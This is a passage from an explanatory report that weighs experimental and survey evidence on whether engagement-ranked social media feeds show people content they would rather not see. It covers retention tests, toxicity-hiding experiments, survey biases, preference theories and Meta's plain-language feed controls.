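Like other comparisons of whole feeds, the experiments do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feeds also used measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues add that the chronological feeds usually had some quality filters too, and that the experiments measured only how viewers responded, not how the ranking affected what people chose to post. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, since it involves no attempt to find out what users want.

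Platforms got different results when they kept engagement ranking but changed the quality terms. YouTube began to demote videos that its classifier labeled trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some quality terms for a random group of users. The most important of these terms demoted clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

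A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that Facebook was losing users' attention because of its quality terms. This mistake is a serious risk because launch tests usually last a week or two, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie employees' performance metrics strongly to engagement. Cunningham writes that senior leaders care more about retention, and would generally give up significant amounts of engagement for a small increase in retention.

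The reversal can also happen quickly. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026), a secondary account, engagement rose on the first day when Pinterest stopped diversifying its feed, but after the first week a measure of time spent had fallen by more than 2%.

Roose and colleagues do not report how long Facebook's "bad for the world" test ran. Visits fell in early tests, but they might have recovered with time, as YouTube's watch time did. The losses might also have been permanent, because people may tire of clickbait but not of partisan posts.

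### Do people return to what they value?

The experiments with quality terms suggest that the main conflict may be between short-term engagement and retention, which are both behavior, rather than between behavior and what people say they want. For example, a person might click on a misleading headline today, feel cheated, and open the app a little less often next month. If most of the divergence arises this way, a platform could correct it by measuring behavior over a longer period, without surveying users.

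In 2012, YouTube began to rank videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose. YouTube later added surveys, likes and dislikes to a measure it calls "viewer satisfaction". Participants in one workshop agreed that actions requiring effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be better signs that someone will keep using a platform. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly found that saving items and exploring them in depth were among the best predictors of later use, while browsing a lot of content superficially was often a misleading signal. It also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, but this was only a correlation, and keen users probably do both.

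One reason to doubt that retention can replace stated preferences is that the published results of the long experiments include no answers from users about what they saw. YouTube used a classifier to label videos as trashy, and Facebook used quality terms to identify clickbait posts. Users' eventual behavior matched those labels, but it is an assumption that their own ratings would have matched too.

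Ratings of value do not seem to predict return visits very well. Bakhshi and colleagues tried to predict whether people would come back to a video feed the next day from their activity over the previous 28 days and other data. They then included each person's answer to one of three survey questions about a single video. The surveys ran in 18 countries and received between 58,872 and 76,263 answers each.

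| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behavior and other data, no survey | 78.0% |
| Plus whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| Plus whether it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Plus whether the user expected to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference, even though people's answers to the questions were related. Within the same type of content, a person's average answer about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with their average for "worth your time" and 0.58 with their average for interests.

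One interpretation is that people return to a feed for reasons other than the value they find in it, such as habit. But next-day return is a narrow measure of retention, and people may watch dozens of videos in a day, so their opinion of one video probably wouldn't reveal much about whether they return. The question about returning may predict return better partly because people answer it with a forecast, which can draw on things their past behavior doesn't reveal, such as plans to travel the next day.

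Several companies at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. A company will naturally prefer survey questions that correlate with retention. Bakhshi and colleagues designed theirs specifically to predict it, and their system now promotes videos likely to get a positive answer. That may well improve the feed, but it uses surveys to pursue the company's retention target more accurately, so it would not correct the problem if people kept returning to something they did not value.

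In 2018, Facebook overhauled its News Feed to favor posts that led to what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reports that Facebook's point system counted a like as 1, a reaction such as an angry face as 5 and a significant comment as 30. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had predicted, but the number of people using it each day mostly improved. Yet when the company's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, they found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

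Retention seems to have risen here while people's assessment of the feed fell. But in another Facebook test that year, listed by Cunningham and colleagues, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5% compared with a holdout group. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between the two groups.

Both sets of results could be right. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted to suit the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even split between positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Repeated surveys could detect the harm from this change, but a comparison with the holdout group would miss most of it, because both groups saw many of the same new posts. The surveys would also pick up anything else that made people think less of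 Facebook in 2018, when it faced intense criticism.

Better long-term data on satisfaction would help settle the matter, but companies have found it difficult to collect. The effect of most ranking changes on overall satisfaction is too small to detect reliably, even with very large samples. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of satisfaction as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." Retention is much easier to measure, so companies have a practical reason to rely on it whether or not it reflects what their users value.

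## Regret, self-control and experiments that remove unwanted content

Someone who has just spent an hour on YouTube may regret watching a particular video, regret spending the hour even if they enjoyed every video, or think that YouTube should not promote certain videos to anyone. Only the first complaint bears directly on ranking, because a ranking system chooses items, but critics of feeds often treat all three as interchangeable. Regret about time could just as easily follow an hour with a chronological feed, and an opinion about what platforms should promote may have little to do with what the person wants to see.

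### Videos that people regretted watching

For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, gave volunteers a browser extension with a button for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately let them decide what "regret" meant. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them filed a total of 3,362 reports.

YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. But a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations were responsible for at least 70% of all watch time, so we would expect most of the videos people regret to be recommended ones, even if people were no more likely to regret those than other videos.

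Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. The rate for recommended videos was about 45% higher (Mozilla reports 40%), but the difference was only about four videos in 10,000. Both rates probably understate how often people felt regret, because fewer than one volunteer in 20 filed a report.

The comparison also assumes that people were equally likely to report recommended videos and videos they had searched for. They had joined a campaign about YouTube's recommendation algorithm, so they may have been quicker to report the recommended ones. Search would also probably lead to fewer regrets than any system that has to predict what people want, because users type in what they are looking for.

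The videos that Mozilla's volunteers reported regretting had a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for other videos they had recently watched. This is some evidence that engagement is imperfectly correlated with what users say they want. But view counts reflect what everyone clicked on, not just the volunteers, and Mozilla did not measure how long each volunteer watched the video they reported.

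Some of the regrets may have come from poor predictions of engagement. Research assistants compared regretted recommendations with the videos people had watched just before, and judged 43.3% of the recommendations completely unrelated. For example, after one person watched an Art Garfunkel music video, YouTube recommended a video accusing the moderator of a Trump debate of political bias. If YouTube was wrong about what would interest this person, better predictions of engagement might have prevented the regret.

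The assistants thought that only about 12% of the reported videos they reviewed should not be on YouTube, or should not be recommended, under its guidelines. Most regrets were therefore about videos that a moderator would probably leave alone. The ranking algorithm was partly responsible because it selected the regretted videos, but the study cannot show that another ranking system would have done better, because nobody rated the videos it would have chosen. Platforms avoid some of Mozilla's sampling problems in their own surveys about individual items by questioning randomly chosen viewers.

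### Time that people wish they had spent differently

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like, and that social media and smartphones are among the things people most often report having self-control problems with.

In an earlier field experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. That alone proves little, because people will give up things they value if paid enough. But their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of it had been habit.

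Participants could also use a tool to limit their own screen time in advance. This is a better test of self-control, because someone who expects to use an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to set a limit. The tool reduced use substantially without any payment.

From these responses, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on an economic model of habit and temptation, and it does not mean that people dislike 31% of the posts they see. At an event held by The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, Song said that typical adults spend about two and a half hours a day on social media. If the estimate applied to them, self-control problems would account for about 47 minutes of that.

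This is evidence for the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it doesn't show what triggers the impulse. Engagement ranking may contribute, and so may notifications, endless scrolling, autoplay and the habit of reaching for a phone in a queue. The experiment shows that time spent is a flawed measure of how much people want to use social media. It doesn't test any of the three claims about ranking, because it didn't change anyone's feed.

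In another experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of the 61% who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

Leaving Facebook freed up an hour a day on average. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. An overall measure of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks after the break ended, they reported using the Facebook app for 11 fewer minutes a day than the control group, or 22% less.

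People still put a high price on Facebook. In a sample weighted to resemble American Facebook users, the median person wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. A four-week break reduced the amount people asked for another four weeks by at most 14%. After the break, those who took it also knew less about the news and were more likely than the control group to say that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether well-being or these prices better measure what Facebook is worth to its users.

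The sample may have made leaving look easier than it is, because it excluded everyone who wanted $102 or more to deactivate. Deactivation removed friends' posts, groups and event invitations along with the ranking algorithm, so the experiment did not test whether people would have preferred a differently ranked Facebook.

People may also keep using a platform because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). In the 2023 working-paper version, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave the app for four weeks while other students stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have the other students leave too.

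These students kept using TikTok even though, on average, they would have preferred that nobody around them used it. Retention can stay high on a platform its users would rather do without. Fear of missing out could also keep people on a platform with a chronological feed, so this isn't evidence against engagement ranking.

### Opinions about what should spread

Rathje, Robertson and colleagues asked 511 Americans about viral content for *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2023). Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. These views were weakly related to respondents' politics and how much they used social media.

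The survey is good evidence that Americans broadly agree about what platforms should promote. As with Facebook's "bad for the world" question, it is weak evidence about what they want in their own feeds. Respondents also judged kinds of content in the abstract, where few people would endorse misinformation. The survey doesn't support any of the three claims of divergence, because it didn't compare engagement with ratings of particular posts, or one feed with another.

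### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

One way to test whether people dislike hostile posts is to remove them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. The researchers recruited them in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and had them install a browser extension. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity, so people were unlikely to join because of their feelings about it.

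For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded activity. For the next six, it also hid toxic posts and comments for 391 randomly chosen participants. A machine-learning model scored each text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of people who would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, according to the paper, although a later summary in ProMarket by one of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2.

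The experiment removed 6.6% of the posts and comments that the platforms tried to show, usually within half a second. The next post moved up to fill the gap. The average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%.

| Change caused by hiding toxic content | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | Not significant | −6.8% |
| Posts and comments loaded | −23% | Not significant | Not significant |
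| Advertisements loaded | −27% | −5.7% | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | Not significant |

The counts of posts and advertisements include those the extension hid, so hiding them did not automatically lower the totals. The fall in Twitter advertisements was only marginally significant. Likes, reposts and new posts showed no consistent change. The losses were mostly in private behavior, such as reading comments, and people may be happy to read an argument they would not want to be seen endorsing.

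The effects on time were small in absolute terms. Across the three platforms, people spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day, out of roughly 47. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Taken at face value, these imprecise estimates mean that about four-fifths of the lost time went to other sites. This suggests that a platform could lose users to its competitors if it removes toxic posts and they don't.

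People also wrote less toxic posts, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. People may pick up the tone of what they read, or they may have had fewer insults to answer.

The overall fall in engagement is less certain than the table suggests. Each person contributed 56 days of data, and data from the same person tend to be similar from day to day. When the researchers accounted for this in a more conventional way, the fall across all platforms was not significant at the usual 5% level, though the result for Facebook and the fall in the toxicity of users' own posts remained significant.

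The extension also hid some harmless content, because hiding a toxic post hid the visible comments beneath it, so some of the effect could come from gaps in conversations. The study had no comparison group with posts hidden at random, which would have helped to test this. The mix of topics barely changed, however, so the loss of interest was not due to politics disappearing from people's feeds.

### Curiosity about a hateful post

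The same researchers then ran a survey experiment to find out why toxic posts hold attention. They told 4,120 Americans that they needed someone to transcribe 100 social media posts, and had each person transcribe two for practice. The second post was either toxic or a milder version of similar length. In one pair, the toxic post expressed hatred of Black people and the milder one expressed hatred of Mondays. In the other, the toxic post was an obscene insult and the milder one was "You are very misguided."

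Participants could click to see three comments under the post, though doing so took time and earned them nothing. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 posts, in an auction that gave them a reason to answer honestly. Most of them also rated how entertaining the practice posts were.

| | Hateful post instead of milder one | Obscene insult instead of milder one |
|---|---|---|
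| Opened the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Payment requested | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating, out of 100 | 35.2 → 23.9 | 33.8 → 38.9 |

Across both pairs, toxic posts raised the share of people who opened the comments by 6.1 percentage points, from a little over 30%. People who saw the posts that drew more clicks did not accept less money to read others like them, though they should have if clicks were a good measure of value. The hateful post drew more clicks even though people found it less entertaining and asked for slightly more money afterwards.

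This is a small, clear example of imperfect correlation, but it depends on a single pair of posts. People may be more curious about the replies to a declaration of racial hatred than about the replies to a complaint about Mondays. The difference in payment was about 5% of the average request, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded their pilot study or people who had misunderstood the instructions. People might also charge more to type out racist sentences than to scroll past them.

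However, people found the obscene insult more entertaining than the polite version and did not ask for more money for it. So people can enjoy some posts and not others even when the filter treats those posts alike.

### Whether users wanted the toxic posts

The field experiment shows that toxic posts hold attention, but it doesn't show whether users wanted them. People would have spent less time on Facebook whether they lost posts they enjoyed or posts that annoyed them into reading the comments. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) examines the second possibility. In its model, a platform that sells advertising can profit from posts that harm its users if those posts also make them stay longer. A subscription platform has no such incentive, at least when its value doesn't depend on how many other people use it,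 because harmful posts make people less willing to pay.

Engagement fell most among participants whose feeds had been more toxic than average before the experiment. The researchers suggest that these people were more tolerant of toxic posts, or even liked them. That is possible, but the extension also had more posts to hide in their feeds, which could also explain the larger drop.

The final survey came closest to asking what people wanted, by measuring how much participants valued keeping the extension for another month. It found no significant difference in that value, or in well-being, between participants for whom the extension had hidden toxic posts and everyone else. Only about half of the participants could be matched to a survey response, so the survey could have missed a modest benefit, and participants did not know exactly what the extension was doing. Still, there is no sign that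 people preferred the cleaner feeds, and therefore no evidence that the unfiltered feeds fell short of them.

The abstract by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues has also become more cautious. In January 2025, they wrote that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned. In the May 2026 revision, they leave this out and say that toxic content triggers curiosity and increases engagement.

The experiment did not change how the platforms ranked posts, since their algorithms kept choosing equally toxic content for both groups. It can show how toxic posts in a feed affect users, but not how many of those posts are there because of engagement ranking. The French audit of Twitter provides some evidence on that question. It found that toxic posts made up a larger share of people's feeds than of everything published by the accounts they followed.

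### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

A follow-up experiment gives a stronger reason not to assume that people are better off without toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. For one group, they hid a matching share of posts at random, a control the earlier experiment lacked.

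Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no effect, so disruption of the feed alone cannot explain the result. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main experiment ended.

Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, which may explain the harm. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers than from organizations and big creators. It was also greater for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognizable side came from the user's own side. A friend's rude post about the other party may be part of a conversation that the user wants to follow. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that selecting posts by what people said they wanted left the share attacking the other side almost unchanged.

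The size of the effect is surprising, since leaving Facebook entirely had improved well-being by only 0.09 SD in the 2018 experiment. More than half of the roughly 1,400 people who completed the first survey were missing from the main analysis, although the researchers found no sign that the filter had caused people to drop out. Mental health is also a separate question from what people want to see, since a person could feel lonelier without toxic posts and still prefer not to see them.

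### Changing the ranking instead

Experiments that change the ranking can show whether it affects how much toxic content people see. In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) randomly assigned some of them to a feed of randomly chosen posts. Their exposure to hateful content about minorities fell by 27%, so the usual ranking had been increasing it. Their overall use of the platform fell by 35%.

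A random feed also stops showing cricket to cricket fans, so the fall in use is weak evidence of how much people wanted the hateful posts. But users with random feeds shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that at least some users wanted such posts independently of the algorithm. The experiment measured behavior, so it cannot show whether people were glad to have seen the toxic posts.

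Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky that compared an engagement-based feed with a reverse-chronological one and with an algorithm called "diversified extremity". Both alternatives exposed people to less toxic content while preserving their enjoyment. This suggests that people can do without the extra hostility that engagement ranking brings, at least on Bluesky. But the result doesn't show that engagement ranking gave people a worse feed by their own standards, because they enjoyed the alternatives only about as much.

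## Whether stated preferences are a sound standard

A defender of engagement ranking could accept every survey result so far and still deny that feeds fail their users. People may say they want serious news but watch videos of fights, and their viewing may be the better guide to what they want. If so, a gap between engagement and survey answers would reflect a flaw in the survey.

### Respectable answers

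People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. This bias could make what users want appear to diverge from what they engage with even when it doesn't, because people may engage most with posts they are embarrassed to want. Users would then rate an engagement-ranked feed lower than it deserved.

The bias would have to be strong to explain the gap in ratings of political posts in the 2023 Twitter audit. Participants rated political posts in the engagement feed about 0.065 points lower than those in the chronological feed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Angry posts made up 62% of the political posts in the engagement feed and 52% in the chronological feed. If people understated only their liking for angry posts, they would have to do so by an average of 0.65 points to produce the gap, equivalent to rating about two in three angry posts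 one point too low. A smaller bias would be enough if the engagement feed's angry posts were also angrier, or if people were also embarrassed about liking other kinds of posts.

The feed rebuilt from participants' answers also showed posts attacking the other political side about as often as the engagement feed did, so participants did not answer like people trying to seem tolerant. Platforms have also found that users admit to feeling fairly positive about nudity and partisan posts. Social desirability bias is probably a bigger problem when researchers ask what should go viral or what is good for the world than when they ask what someone wants to see.

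### Wording and scales

Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had found that users often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second to get around people's reluctance to admit things about themselves. But the answer to an indirect question may not reflect the user's own reaction, because a user may find a post funny and still expect it to enrage other people.

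Asking whether a post is good for the world also measures something different from asking whether someone likes it. These differences do not make survey answers meaningless, but a study has to ask about the thing it makes claims about. To support the claim that feeds show people posts they would rather not see, a study has to ask people whether they want to see those posts.

Rating scales cause a different problem. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of those five answers are favorable, so the share of favorable answers depends heavily on the labels. Comparing answers to the same question about two feeds is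 safer than relying on the share for one feed.

A company can also try different wordings until one produces a convenient result. Outside researchers can guard against this by registering their questions before they collect data, as the Twitter auditors did.

### Rating is slower than scrolling

For their mock news feed, Kim and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that people view three Facebook posts in 20 seconds, or about seven seconds each. Participants in the Twitter audit rated about 18 different posts in a survey of about half an hour, which is up to 100 seconds per post. Spending that long answering questions about a post may make it seem less worthwhile than it would at a glance.

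This objection applies less to platforms' own surveys, which usually ask one question about a post the person has just seen in their feed. Facebook and Kuaishou changed their rankings based on the answers, and ratings improved. Barua and colleagues collected preferences while people were watching YouTube Shorts, and the videos people had asked for held their attention.

Ratings of single posts, even when collected in the feed, also fail to measure how people feel about seeing many similar posts. Someone might say yes to each of twenty cat videos and still be tired of cats by the tenth. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people compare whole feeds, as the Bluesky interview study did.

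### Answers are free

Economists often trust choices over answers because people can say a documentary is worthwhile without spending an hour watching it. One remedy is to ask questions that force people to make trade-offs. In a coin task that Kim and colleagues borrowed from economics, participants had to spend exactly ten coins, so asking for more of one kind of post meant asking for less of another. However, the coins were not money, and spending them did not change anyone's real feed.

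Choices with real consequences avoid this weakness, but the evidence from them is mixed. People set limits on their own screen time, yet the median Facebook user wanted $100 to give up the site for four weeks.

Time spent on a post is also weaker evidence of what people want than it seems. Seven seconds is so little time that a user may never consider whether a post is worth it, even if hundreds of such posts take up the whole evening.

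### Why so few people use the controls

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than the follow button. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) found that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. If people really objected to their feeds, one might expect more of them to use these controls or opt out.

This is largely because people keep the settings they are given. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta document, that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, about a control that hides like counts on posts. When people had to turn the control on themselves, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when it was on by default.

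If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 34% of people would keep whichever setting they were given, so their inaction is almost no evidence of what they want. But the same figures are a problem for critics of platforms, because 65% of people whose like counts were hidden turned them back on. Among people who changed the setting, about 90 chose to see like counts for every one who chose to hide them. Few people may use a control because few want it, and a company can test this by changing the default for a random group.

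Effort also affects whether users express their preferences. Young users told Meta in surveys that changing their notification settings was "overwhelming". One platform at the workshop increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible controls.

When people do use negative controls, such as clicking the "X" on a post, their choices tend to agree with their survey answers. In 2022, Facebook tested ranking posts by how likely people were to dismiss them. The change improved ratings of whether posts were worth people's time and raised by 3.9% the share of people who said posts helped them understand political issues.

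Few people left Twitter's ranked feed, which is consistent with the survey evidence. Participants in the audit slightly preferred that feed overall, so based on their answers, we would also have expected most people to stay.

### Whether answers predict return visits

Survey answers would be a more convincing standard if they predicted what people did later. Some of the survey models discussed at the workshop correlated with retention, depending on the wording of the question, the time scale and whether the company counted views or visits. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this in 2024. In the test that Bakhshi and colleagues later published, adding predicted survey answers to the ranking raised visits by only 0.03%.

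On one platform, predicted answers typically have a correlation of 0.2 with actual answers. This figure does not measure the link between predicted answers and retention, but it suggests why that link might be weak. If actual answers had a correlation of 0.3 with return visits, and the predictions were related to visits only through those answers, the predictions would have a correlation of just 0.06 with return visits (0.2 × 0.3). The real figure could be higher because the models also use data on past behavior, which can forecast visits by itself. In that case, a good forecast would not show that the answers were informative.

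If survey answers predicted retention poorly, that would not show that the answers were wrong. Judging them by retention assumes that people return to a feed because they want what is in it, which is part of what the surveys are meant to test.

### If actions have authority

When Meta described its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons in 2022, it said that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind. More data on how often this happens would not settle whether the platform should follow the like or the request.

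On the revealed-preference view, a platform should follow what people do. Adults can decide how to spend their evenings, and a researcher who overrules their choices by appealing to their ideals may be promoting the researcher's own. Even a strong habit can be a reasonable choice. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy model a person who knows that consuming something now will make them want more of it later, and decides that it is still worth consuming.

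If this view is right, the gap between engagement and survey answers comes mostly from flaws in the answers. Only people's own actions could show that an engagement-ranked feed falls short, and a drop in ratings as engagement rises would not be evidence of harm.

But people's actions can also conflict with each other. The rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model would have no use for a tool that limits their future screen time, yet real people use such tools. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. So even on this view, short-term engagement can be a poor proxy for what people do later, and a company could correct this by running longer experiments.

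### If reflection has authority

*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms trained on behavior get people's preferences wrong when psychological biases influence that behavior. It distinguishes "wants", which bring an immediate reward, from "shoulds", which put long-term benefits first. More accurate predictions would not solve the problem, because an algorithm that perfectly predicted impulsive clicks would still serve impulses.

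Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a "smart pantry" that learns what to stock from what its owner eats. If the owner wants to eat better but snacks at midnight, the pantry will keep stocking snacks.

Philosophers call the owner's wish to eat better a second-order preference, a preference about which of one's own desires to act on. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommendation systems cannot infer such preferences from behavior and could hardly serve them without asking. It quotes an example by Schuster and Lazar of someone who falls for celebrity clickbait but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does. One reason to favor the reflective preference is that it involves a judgment against the impulse, while the impulse involves no judgment about the reflective preference.

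It is less clear how much reflection is enough. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose that the standard should be what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgment to all the available information. No feed survey comes close to that. Someone who taps "worth my time" between two videos may be thinking no more carefully than when they tap "like".

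People may also reject more of their feed the longer they think about it, as the participants interviewed in the Bluesky study seemed to do. And what people conclude on reflection can be wrong. Someone planning their week on Monday morning may underestimate how much they will need a silly video on Friday night.

If what people say they want on reflection is the right standard, the survey evidence suggests that engagement is an imperfect measure of it, and that feeds ranked by engagement do worse than feeds that take survey answers into account. How much worse depends on how carefully people considered their answers. It would be a real harm if optimizing for engagement made feeds worse by this standard, but the survey evidence does not test whether it does.

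Morewedge and colleagues propose more than asking people what they prefer. Designers could also move algorithms from wants towards shoulds by using a longer time horizon, according to *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, Boston University's summary of their argument. A believer in revealed preference might recommend the same thing, but would still disagree with Morewedge and colleagues about a user who returns every day for years and wishes they didn't.

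### If wellbeing has authority

A third possibility is that clicks and survey answers are both imperfect signs of the real target, which is how well someone's life is going. Kleinberg and colleagues describe what they call "inversion problems", in which the goal depends on a mental state that can only be inferred from behavior. In one of their examples, an algorithm that learns from radiologists' diagnoses predicts what a doctor would write down in the moment, possibly while tired, but a hospital wants the doctor's considered judgment. People also answer surveys in the moment, so their answers need the same kind of interpretation.

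On this view, a gap between engagement and survey answers shows that at least one is misleading, but not which one. A feed that scores worse in a survey is not necessarily worse for its users, so claims that a feed falls short or has declined need evidence about users' wellbeing itself.

Evidence about how ranking affects wellbeing is hard to get because the effects are usually small. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A simple experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Effects on narrower outcomes are easier to detect. For example, hiding like counts on Instagram reduced users' reports of comparing themselves unfavorably with others by 2% but had no measurable effect on general wellbeing.

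### Evidence that counts on more than one view

Some options can be ranked without deciding whether to trust what people do or what they say. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose counting one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If the person's choices conflict, their basic rule does not rank the options unless there is a reason to disregard some of those choices.

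Applying the same caution to feeds means looking for cases where engagement and survey answers agree. The political posts in Twitter's feed are not such a case, because the algorithm predicted that people would engage with them but people's answers favored the chronological ones. In the Facebook Reels and Kuaishou experiments, engagement and ratings both rose when the companies added predicted survey answers to their rankings, so the old feeds fell short of the new ones by either standard. This evidence of a shortfall does not depend on which preference has authority, but it mostly shows a small effect.

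### Requests in users' own words

Facebook now has to decide how much weight to give users' requests. On October 13, 2026, Meta introduced a version of its "Your Algorithm" control on Facebook that lets users describe in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations can change within the same session, according to the announcement quoted in Sunil (2026), *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. Instagram had offered an earlier form for Reels since December 2025.

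The control works in both the main feed and Reels. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. This could help with an ambiguity in engagement data, since someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the awards or the dress.

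Meta combines a user's request with existing signals, including behavioral data, according to Trattner's *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. After that, the user's behavior presumably matters more again.

Trattner, who researches news recommendation, gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. Suppose this person asks Facebook to stop, and a week later watches a video about it to the end. If Facebook should defer to what people do, the video is new evidence that the request is out of date. But if it should defer to what people decide on reflection, the request should stand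 until the person withdraws it, because they may have made it to avoid being drawn back in.

Requests and behavior conflict in practice. Instagram users were more likely to like videos that matched their declared interests, but they spent 10% less time on each than on other videos. In a system that combines requests and behavior, the weight given to each determines how much effect a request has.

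Trattner proposes letting users decide how binding a request is. A pause or removal would last as long as the user specified, even if they watched a related video, while "show less" could adapt to their behavior. He suggests testing whether excluded topics come back early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears compared with a suitable baseline. TikTok already tells users that its topic controls will not remove a subject entirely.

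In 2024, workshop participants hoped that language models would make controls easier to use, but doubted that many people would write full sentences to an algorithm when so few used simpler buttons. Facebook's follow-up questions may help, since prompts have increased the use of controls elsewhere, but the questions reach only people who have already tapped a button. Trattner points out that people who never open the settings still need safe defaults, even if the controls improve.

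## Whether the case for divergence needs evidence on polarization

Critics who say that engagement ranking fails users often cite political polarization as proof. Researchers who study feeds usually measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own. They often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether feeds widen this gap, partly because they changed the feed in different ways.

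### Switching the ranking off and on

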